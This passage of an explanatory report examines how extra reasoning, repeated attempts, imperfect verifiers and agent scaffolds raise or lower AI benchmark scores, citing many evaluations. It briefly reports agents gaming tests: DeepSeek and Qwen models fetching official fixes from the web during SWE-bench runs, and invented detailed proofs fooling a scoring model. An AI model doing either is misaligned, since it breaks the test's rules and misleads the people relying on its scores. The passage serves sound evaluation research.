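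An operator can tell whether a higher context or output limit would help by checking how the failed runs ended. If many hit a limit, it makes sense to raise that limit until few do before judging the menu or the documents. If they ended with a wrong or incomplete answer, a higher limit is unlikely to help much, and a different model may help more. In a small trial by Xu and colleagues, two weaker models failed 65 runs, some with long menus and some without. Retrying alone solved 16 of the 65, retrying with four times the output limit solved 27, and giving the same tasks to GPT-5.6 Luna solved 64.

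## When more reasoning or more attempts lower the score

*Test-time compute* is the computation that a model uses while answering. An operator can add more of it by letting the model reason for longer, take more steps or try the task several times. When Xu and colleagues raised the output limit, most of the models that had been hitting it recovered nearly everything they had lost. Whether extra test-time compute can also hurt depends on how the operator adds it.

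### A higher limit and a higher effort setting

Suppose an operator raises the limit on an agent's total tokens from 1 million to 10 million and doesn't tell the agent. Given the same random choices, the agent reads and writes the same text as under the old limit, up to the millionth token. If it finishes before then, its answer is the same. If it is still working, the old limit would have ended the run in failure, and the new one gives it a chance to succeed. The higher limit therefore can't lower the expected score. This is about as close as an agent gets to free disposal in the economist's sense, because the agent leaves the spare tokens unused and its prompt doesn't change.

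This argument depends on two conditions. The agent must not know about the limit, because an agent that knows its limit is higher may work differently from the start. A run that hits the limit must also count as a failure. If the tester instead scores the agent's latest answer when the tokens run out, a higher limit could let the agent replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The free-disposal argument doesn't apply to an effort setting, which changes the model's behaviour from the first token, so stopping a high-effort run early doesn't reproduce a low-effort run. More effort may still help, but only if the extra reasoning improves more answers than it makes worse.

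### Changing a right answer

Once a model has found the right answer, further reasoning can only keep that answer or replace it with a wrong one. Suppose each round of reasoning corrects 20 per cent of a model's wrong answers and makes 5 per cent of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy then moves towards 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80 per cent, whatever its starting accuracy.

| Further rounds | Easy questions | Hard questions |
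|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 91.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Very many | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The model does worse on the easy questions because it starts with 19 right answers for every wrong one, even though it is four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Real models are probably less likely to spoil right answers on easy questions than on hard ones, which would reduce the loss. A model that could tell when it was right would avoid the loss entirely by stopping, but assuming that a model can stop without losing anything means assuming it has this ability.

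*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) looks for "flip events", in which real models change their answers, and links extended reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes "verbose" overthinking, which wastes tokens but leaves the answer right, from "harmful" overthinking, which makes it wrong. A method that shortens reasoning may reduce the waste without preventing the errors.

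Whether a model abandons a right answer also depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeated answers without telling them whether any was correct. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, the models reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software repairs, they kept their correct answers. The software agents could run code to check their work, while the HealthBench models had no tools, which may explain the difference.

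### Fixing on irrelevant details

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern known as *inverse scaling*. In the simplest, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, so the answer is always two, but the prompt also includes irrelevant statements about probability or some Python code.

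They tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled test, they asked each model for more or less reasoning, with phrases such as "think harder" and, for most models, a specified number of tokens. In the natural test, they gave no such instruction, collected five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer in the controlled test, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with the probability statements and to about 80 per cent with the Python code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same with the probability statements and improved with the code. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop, but only in the natural test. When the prompt included five distracting statements, its accuracy fell from 70 per cent for its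 shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest.

R1's drop is much larger than Claude's, but it is weaker evidence that more reasoning does harm. The longest of five answers may be long because the model was already confused, in which case stopping it sooner wouldn't have helped. In the controlled test, Gema and colleagues decided how much reasoning to request, so confusion can't explain why some of Claude's answers were longer than others.

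Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that a model would typically start with the irrelevant material, consider the simple answer, and then go back to the irrelevant material. The model seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt. That is reasonable when every detail matters, but more reasoning gives the model more time to do it even when some details don't.

The same thing happened with more realistic data, when the models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time, but as it reasoned for longer, it relied more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were much weaker predictors. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt largely solved the problem.

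Results on logic puzzles were less consistent. In the natural test, longer answers were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1. In the controlled test, Claude's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as its reasoning got longer, and most of the changes in o3's accuracy were within the margin of error. The token limit doesn't explain the errors, since the largest puzzles take about 6,400 tokens to solve directly and the models could use 16,000 for reasoning.

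Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out inverse scaling, and they found none on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results prove that longer reasoning can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary work, where prompts full of irrelevant material are common. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural test on four benchmarks. Without distracting text, longer answers were more accurate on two of them and less accurate on the other two. When distracting text was added, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model. The warning about confused models applies here too, but the comparison suggests that distracting text and long reasoning may do more harm together than separately.

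### Deliberating instead of acting

An agent has a further way to waste its reasoning, which is to think about what a tool would return when it could simply call the tool. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, examined about 4,000 runs in which 19 models tried to fix real software faults. They describe three patterns:

- The agent keeps extending its plan and hardly carries any of it out.
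- After an error, the agent issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- The agent stops because it has predicted the outcome and hasn't checked it.

A language model rated each run from 0 to 10 on how much the agent relied on its own reasoning over feedback from its environment. Among models trained to reason, each one-point increase in this rating was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

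That correlation doesn't mean that less reasoning would have helped. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at two effort levels, it fixed 29.1 per cent of the faults at high effort and 21.0 per cent at low effort. Its average overthinking rating, which measures how detached an agent is from its environment, was also lower at high effort, at 2.43 compared with 2.77. Low ability may also raise a model's rating, since smaller models tended to have higher ratings in the two families that Cuadron and colleagues compared by size.

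*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate computers, shows the same contrast more clearly. Across ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens per round succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.70. But when each model switched from low to high effort, five did significantly better, four did about the same, and one did worse. Comparing different models can therefore suggest that more reasoning lowers the score, even when raising a single model's effort improves it.

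Gemini 3.5 Flash was the model that did worse, and its success rate fell from 13.5 to 3.0 per cent. At high effort it got stuck in repetitive reasoning loops and reached its 20-step limit in 92 per cent of its failed rounds. As in the truncated runs of Xu and colleagues, the extra reasoning lowered the score by using up a limit. A higher limit might recover some of the loss, but a model stuck in a loop may stay in it longer.

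### Scores at several effort levels

The best-known evidence that more effort often fails to help is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The paper compares three Claude models with and without extended reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

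The abstract goes further and says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 cases include ties. If effort made no difference, chance would produce 21 or more such results out of 36 about one time in five, even without ties. The count is therefore poor evidence of harm, though it suggests that the gains were small or unreliable. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model reasons for much longer.

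Newer models mostly do better with more effort. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in large companies, the GPT-6 and Claude models that offer effort settings gained at every step. Going from high to extra-high effort added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Four other models had at least one step down:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
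| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |

A dash marks a level that the model doesn't offer separately. Every drop is smaller than 2 points and within the margin of error, so *Argo-Bench* doesn't attribute any of them to effort. Qwen's drop may still be real, because its context window is shorter than the other models' and longer reasoning fills it sooner. All 65 runs that exhausted the context window were Qwen's.

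Other tests found large gains. On *GIM* (2026), which combines several kinds of reasoning in each task, raising effort from low to high improved six models' scores by about as much as the gap between two distinct frontier models. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55 per cent of episodes at low effort and all at high effort. In a harder version of the test, its completion rate rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Each condition had only 20 episodes, but a change of that size is very unlikely to be luck.

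Small samples can make extra effort look harmful. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on an analysis of particle-physics data, scoring it as a percentage of an expert's result. The average was 36 per cent at medium effort, 49 at high and 38 at the maximum, but each average comes from only three sessions, and the three at medium effort ranged from 8 to 89 per cent. The only clear difference was at low effort, where no session scored above 11 per cent.

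A flat result can be just as misleading. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels on two software tasks because it already had full marks at the default level. One task had seemed to leave room for improvement, with 29 of 31 operations marked correct, until the researchers found that faults in their own checking program had caused the two missing marks.

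An average gain also does not establish weak dominance, which has to hold on every task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared the tasks that agents solved at neighbouring effort levels. More effort often solved more tasks in total but failed on some that the same model had solved with less. Some of these failures are bound to be chance. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of solving a task at each level, it will solve the task at the lower level and fail at the higher one in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of paired runs. The paper acknowledges this explanation. To find out whether more effort lowers the success rate on a particular task, a tester has to run that task many times at each level.

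### How success grows with the token budget

The strongest evidence that more compute helps comes from tests in which researchers raised the token budget. In cyber tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. About 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cyber challenges needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59 per cent on simulated attacks of 7 and 32 steps, with no sign of a plateau.

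McFadyen and colleagues, who also work at the Institute, extended this to other subjects. They gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
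| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models. The usual budgets on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are already large, which helps explain the small gains there. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra compute making no difference, since its budget rose more than 600-fold. The Institute's explanation, reported in The Decoder's news article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, is that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

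These results hold for budgets of up to about 100 million tokens in the cyber tests and up to between 5 and 30 million elsewhere, though some models stopped improving sooner. On the 32-step attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. All ten models tested on the narrow cyber challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

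McFadyen and colleagues' curves can't fall, however, because they count a run as solved from its first correct answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. In half of the runs in the main experiment, the model was also told whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the other runs by their first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The upward curves are good evidence that models with larger budgets find more correct answers, but they can't show how often a model would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

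This way of counting is realistic for cyberattacks, because an attacker who breaks into a system usually knows the attack has worked and has no reason to undo it. It is less realistic for medical advice, where nobody tells the model which of its answers was best.

McFadyen and colleagues also kept the reasoning limit for each call fixed and raised only the limit on the whole run. They ran every model at high effort, with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call, because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that budget. A model may therefore do better on that benchmark with a larger total budget, even if longer reasoning in each call would make it do worse.

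Small token budgets are most likely to mislead testers about long tasks. According to The Decoder, the number of tokens an agent needs rises as a power of the time a human expert would take, based on 78 cyber tasks from the AI Security Institute and 211 software tasks from METR, a research institute. The AI Security Institute deliberately caps models at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates how long a task they can handle, and says this artificially lowers success rates. Without the cap, the models succeed too often for the estimate to work.

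### Several attempts and one answer

Repeated attempts seem safer than longer reasoning, because a later attempt can't spoil an earlier one. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

which never falls as k grows. With a 40 per cent chance per attempt, three attempts include a right answer 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4 per cent of the time. Researchers call this measure *pass@k*.

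A user usually needs one answer, though, and something has to pick it. Whatever does so is the *verifier*, which might be a test suite, a vote or a model that scores answers. Pass@k is the success rate with a perfect verifier. If the agent instead takes a majority vote of three, it is right when all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2 per cent.

That is less than half of pass@3 and worse than the 40 per cent for a single attempt. More votes lower the score further, as the third column shows. Voting helps when the chance of success per attempt is above 50 per cent, as in the fourth column.

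| Attempts | At least one right (40% question) | Majority right (40% question) | Majority right (80% question) | Average of the two votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 89.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 31.7% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| 9 | 99.0% | 26.7% | 98.0% | 62.3% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15.4% | almost 100% | 57.7% |

The last column is for a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Accuracy first rises, mainly because voting quickly improves the answers to the easy questions. Once those are nearly all right, the continuing losses on the hard questions outweigh any further gain. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this rise and fall in real systems and also attributes it to the mixture of easy and hard questions. It also shows how to estimate the best number of votes from a small number of questions. This is useful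 because tests with three and five votes would both suggest that voting helps.

The calculation for the hard question assumes that the wrong answers are all the same, as they must be on a yes-or-no question. If the wrong answers all differ and the agent breaks ties at random, two right answers out of three still win, and a single right answer now has a one-in-three chance of being picked. The success rate of three attempts becomes 35.2 + 43.2 / 3 = 49.6 per cent, which is better than one attempt. Voting therefore does the most harm when a model keeps making the same mistake.

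Extra attempts can also lower the score, even with a perfect verifier, if they share a fixed token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Switching to ten short runs raised the success rate from 50.1 to 78.4 per cent on HealthBench and from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath the average gain was under 3 points, and three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse with ten short runs. Pass@k can't fall when each added attempt gets the full budget, but it could fall here because each short run had fewer tokens than the long one.

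### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Programmers can often replace a vote with a test suite and let an agent keep trying until its program passes. But a wrong program can sometimes pass too, which is called a *false positive*. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that further attempts don't make a false positive any less likely, so retrying can't raise accuracy above a certain level, however much compute the agent uses.

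If right programs always pass and a share f of wrong ones pass too, the first program to pass is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p is 40 per cent and f is 10 per cent, that is 87 per cent. If p is 5 per cent and f is still 10 per cent, it is only 34 per cent, because most of the programs that pass are then wrong.

In this model, extra attempts never reduce the number of right programs, but they can still lower the score if submitting a wrong program is worse than submitting nothing. Suppose the agent cannot solve half of the tasks and has a 40 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of the others. One in ten wrong programs passes. A right program earns a point, a wrong one that passes loses a point, and submitting nothing scores zero.

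| Attempts allowed | Right programs per 100 tasks | Wrong programs submitted | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 36.6 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 41.5 | 26.7 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 43.4 | 39.1 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 43.5 | 50.4 | −7.0 |

By the tenth attempt, the agent has solved nearly everything it can, and further attempts mostly add chances for a wrong program to pass the tests. In experiments on short programming tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when these false positives were penalized. A benchmark that gives zero for both a wrong program and no program would not show this effect.

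A stronger model doesn't remove the problem. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the wrong answers of stronger models pass a fixed set of checks more often. Stroebl and colleagues found that false positives are a bigger obstacle for weaker models. Both findings can be true, because a stronger model also makes fewer errors. If a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and a fifth of its errors pass, about 2 per cent of its passing answers are wrong. If a weak model is right 40 per cent of the time and a tenth of its errors pass, about 13 per cent of its passing answers are wrong.

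Adding verifiers doesn't always help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that asking more language models to judge an answer can make them more likely to accept a wrong one if they have the same blind spots. The same arithmetic applies as in voting: if a certain kind of wrong answer fools each judge 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three judges will accept it 64.8 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine 73.3 per cent.

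An imperfect verifier can still be very useful when there are only a few attempts. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 several times at low effort and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking rating. The success rate rose from 21.0 per cent with one attempt to 27.3 per cent with two and 30.3 per cent with three. The three attempts together cost $200 less than a single attempt at high effort, which had a slightly lower success rate of 29.1 per cent.

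Trouble starts when there are many attempts and the verifier has a flaw that rare answers happen to exploit. In *best-of-k* selection, a scoring model rates all k answers and the agent submits the one with the highest rating. If the rating errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large for every answer, this does at least as well on average as picking an answer at random, although the winning rating will be too optimistic. But suppose a scoring model gives its highest ratings to a certain kind of wrong answer, such as an invented but very detailed proof. An agent produces this kind of answer in 2 per cent of its attempts, the scoring model judges all the others perfectly, and 60 per cent of those are right. The agent then submits a right answer with probability 0.98^k × (1 − 0.4^k):

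| Attempts | Right answer submitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% |
| 3 | 88.1% |
| 10 | 81.7% |
| 100 | 13.3% |

With 100 attempts, the agent has almost certainly found a right answer but has probably also produced an invented proof, and the scoring model rates the invented proof higher. Engineers call this *over-optimisation* of the scoring model. The average rating of the submitted answer rises with every extra attempt, so an operator who watched only the ratings would see steady improvement while accuracy fell from 88 to 13 per cent.

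## Simple scaffolds against elaborate ones

If an operator has a scoring model pick the best of 100 attempts, the agent can't opt out and submit its first answer. The scoring step is part of the scaffold, which carries it out on every task. A tool leaves the model more freedom, because the model can at least in principle leave it uncalled. Scaffolds restrict a model in three main ways:

- *They fix the order of steps.* Some make the model write a full plan before it can use any tool, even if it would plan better after opening the files.
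- *They rewrite the context.* Many replace older messages with a summary once the prompt gets long.
- *They limit the permitted actions.* OpenHands, a widely used open-source framework, ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action.

Any of these can violate assumption 1, inclusion. For example, a scaffold that requires a plan first rules out a policy that opens the files before planning. The dominance proof then doesn't apply, and the best possible performance may be lower with the more elaborate scaffold. Other restrictions don't lower the best possible performance but can still make a real model fail. A rule against repeating a failing action is one example, since a perfect policy would never repeat one anyway.

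In *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K3 worked out a design for repairing a payments program under the OpenHands scaffold. It then sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. Under two other scaffolds, Kimi used the same design and passed. Across the study, OpenHands ended 55 runs this way, and only one scored above zero.

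Simple scaffolds also have limits. If a scaffold never summarises, a long run can overflow the context window and end, where a more elaborate scaffold would have continued. Usually, each of two scaffolds allows something the other doesn't. As with the contracts and the invoices, there is then no general reason to expect either to do at least as well as the other on every task.

### A short loop and a full framework

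In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues studied the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, runs the plain agent cycle in roughly 100 lines of code, with limits on steps and cost. Its only tool is a shell, which lets the model read, edit and run files by typing commands. The prompt only grows, and the loop adds no guidance on how to approach the task, although the initial instructions may include some.

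OpenHands has the same basic cycle with much more around it:

1. It writes every event to a permanent log, with one file per event.
2. Before each call to the model, it builds the history that the model will see from this log. It can therefore replay a run or start a new branch from an earlier point.
3. It executes all the tool calls in the model's reply, in parallel if the operator allows it. Locks prevent two calls from using the same file, terminal or browser at once.
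4. A stuck detector looks for five patterns, such as repeating an action that fails, alternating between two actions, or writing messages without acting.
5. The run ends when the agent marks the task as finished or the detector stops it.

Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a more sophisticated loop doesn't predict better benchmark results. Much of the code in large scaffolds has nothing to do with solving tasks. In OpenCode, another coding agent, about three fifths of the code is for user interfaces and other software that connects to the agent. So a scaffold with a million lines of code may not interfere with the model any more than one with a thousand.

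A simple scaffold can also leave the model almost no freedom. Agentless (2024), an older example, has the model locate the faulty code, write repairs and rank them, always in that order. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) classifies it as a fixed pipeline with no feedback loop. SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, let the model choose its own steps. GPT-4o solved 38.8 per cent of a set of software faults with Agentless and 23.2 per cent with SWE-agent, according to a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

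GPT-4o's result shows that restricting an agent can raise its score even if it lowers the best score possible. *Lita* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed workflow can hide a model's weakness at finding bugs by itself, because it leaves fewer ways to go wrong. A perfect policy would have done better with more freedom, but GPT-4o probably fell much further short of the best possible score when it had that freedom.

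### Scores on SWE-bench Verified

The software faults come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in Python projects, each with hidden tests that a repair must pass. Guo and colleagues collected published scores on it for many combinations of model and scaffold. At first sight, the choice of scaffold seems to matter much less than it used to. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores range from 33.6 per cent with SWE-agent to 53.6 per cent with PatchPilot, which guides the model through a structured repair. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8 per cent and OpenHands 77.6 per cent, a difference of four tasks.

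Most of the 20-point spread comes from mixing different versions of the model. The lowest score dates from June 2024, when Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other entries use the October 2024 version, at least where the survey specifies one. Without the June entry, the scores run from 49.0 to 53.6 per cent, a spread of less than 5 points.

The survey also groups Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.5, so a reader might mistake Opus 4's score of 73.2 per cent with SWE-agent for a third Opus 4.5 result. The 76.8 per cent for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent came with extended reasoning. With medium reasoning the same pair scored 74.4 per cent, a difference three times as large as the one from changing the scaffold.

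Comparisons of scaffolds on the same model are more informative. A version of SWE-agent with extra tools beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4. The reasoning settings may differ here too, but the more elaborate scaffold's advantage seems to have shrunk with each model.

The four-task difference for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence that the choice of scaffold has stopped mattering, because the benchmark has two faults that can hide differences between scaffolds. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Such a test may fail a good repair from any scaffold. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a remembered solution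 works in any scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

### Swapping the scaffold or running it again

Most published comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so a difference of a few points may be no larger than the variation between two runs of the same scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation by repeating runs with nothing changed, then compared the differences between scaffolds with it. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also cut off the agents' internet access, because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from the web in 71 per cent of their early attempts.

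On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13 per cent, while swapping the model changed 26 per cent. Four of the models also ran on most of the easier tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.5% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
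| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

Claude Code is a full commercial product and mini-SWE-agent is a loop with one tool, but averaged over the four models they differ by only 0.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

The table shows first runs, and a second run can give a different result. When Liu and Han repeated the DeepSeek runs, OpenCode scored 3.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a statistically significant difference. A researcher who had made only the second run would have reported an effect of the scaffold, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

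OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B is too large to explain this way. The likely cause is the output limit. When the limit cut off one of Qwen's responses, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a truncated response, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could still be chance.

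Liu and Han found larger differences in cost. At every step, Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in successes. But with DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grows with every step.

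The differences between scaffolds are also small outside software repair, at least for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a test of spreadsheet editing, no two scaffolds differed by more than 2 points. On a test of data analysis, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### One scaffold, opposite effects

Li and colleagues found much larger effects on harder work. They paired five models with four scaffolds and added the developers' own scaffolds for Claude and GPT. One of their benchmarks was Terminal-Bench 4, whose difficult command-line tasks allow up to eight hours each. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 63:

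| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 | 7 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | 18 |
| The developer's own | 31 | 35 | – |

Pi is a deliberately minimal scaffold, with no planner, stuck detector or limit on the number of turns. GPT-6 Astra did best with it and Claude Opus 5 did worst. Claude ranked above GPT with OpenHands but far below it with Pi.

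Li and colleagues count one run per task, so some of these differences are probably noise. GPT's gain of seven tasks in Pi over OpenHands could easily be chance. Claude's loss of 17 tasks is about three times its standard error, so it is hard to attribute to chance, even though it is one of the largest gaps among many comparisons.

One reason for the contrast may be that Pi sets no time limit on shell commands. If the agent starts a command that never finishes, it waits until the task's time runs out. This happened in 34 Pi runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT set time limits on most of its commands, so it hardly needed the scaffold to set them. A model that doesn't set them has a larger shortfall in Pi than in a scaffold with a default limit.

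Kimi K3 often wrote malformed tool calls and did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Unlike Pi, openJiuwen prompts a model to continue when the output limit cuts it off. It resumed 100 runs this way across the study, and 48 of them scored above zero.

Other comparisons also show no general winner. In *OS-Bench* (2026), a test of moving programs between operating systems, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 of 91 tasks with SWE-agent and 21 with OpenHands, but OpenHands wasn't the best scaffold for every model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise found that changing the scaffold could reverse the ranking of models. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), one scaffold came first with all three models tested, but its lead depended on the model. It beat the nanobot scaffold by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and by 2.1 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

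Mini-SWE-agent has a good record against larger scaffolds on software tasks. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5 per cent of the tasks with it. With their developers' own scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8 per cent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same program, so that later changes could break earlier work. It compared mini-SWE-agent with three richer scaffolds on four models. No richer scaffold completed more series than mini-SWE-agent with the same model, and five of the twelve combinations did clearly worse. These included all three with GLM-5.3-Flash, which trailed by up to 29 points.

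### Plans and several roles

Some scaffolds divide the work among several agents, for example by having one write a plan, another carry it out and a third review the result. The agents may all be the same model with different instructions. The division can help if the reviewer finds mistakes that the worker misses. It can also lose information, because each agent may see only what another wrote down.

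Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three designs on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. He used five models, made three attempts at each question, and registered his predictions in advance. The designs were:

- a plain loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a plan written without any tools, followed by a fresh prompt in which the model carries it out
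- a multi-agent design with a planner, an actor and a rater, who can ask for revisions

The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it answered 56 per cent correctly with the plain loop and 84 per cent with the multi-agent design. These figures exclude attempts affected by a technical fault at Anthropic, which mostly hit the two more structured designs. Counting those attempts as failures narrows the gap from 28 points to 14.

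On the harder questions, the multi-agent design also helped Claude Haiku 4.5, and it helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 once Starace removed the faulty attempts. The advantage was 5.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.6 points for GPT-5.5, neither clearly different from zero. On the easier questions, no model clearly gained when Starace counted all attempts.

The comparison with the plain loop has a serious weakness, which Starace acknowledges. The plain loop gave the model a web browser, while the other two designs gave it web search and a text editor, so the gain for Opus may come from the tools. In Starace's statistical model, those two designs improved Opus's results by about the same amount, so having three roles may have contributed very little.

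The two-stage plan is a fairer comparison for the more elaborate multi-agent design, because both had the same tools. On the harder questions, Gemini answered 86.0 per cent correctly with the two-stage plan, at $0.23 per correct answer, and 75.2 per cent with three roles, at $0.41. But the two-stage plan did badly with Haiku, which answered only 22.6 per cent of the easier questions correctly, 23 points below its score with its best design.

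Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. A separate planning step may help a model more if it can't reason at length first, so his results may overstate how much planners and raters help in ordinary use.

### Longer instructions

A scaffold can also prescribe steps in words instead of code. The model can dispose of an unhelpful instruction only by disobeying it, and developers train models to follow instructions. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested six models on 24 small file tasks with three prompts. The light prompt contained little more than the task. The balanced prompt added a four-step process and a list of files the model could change. The strict prompt prescribed six stages, with criteria for success and instructions for checking the work.

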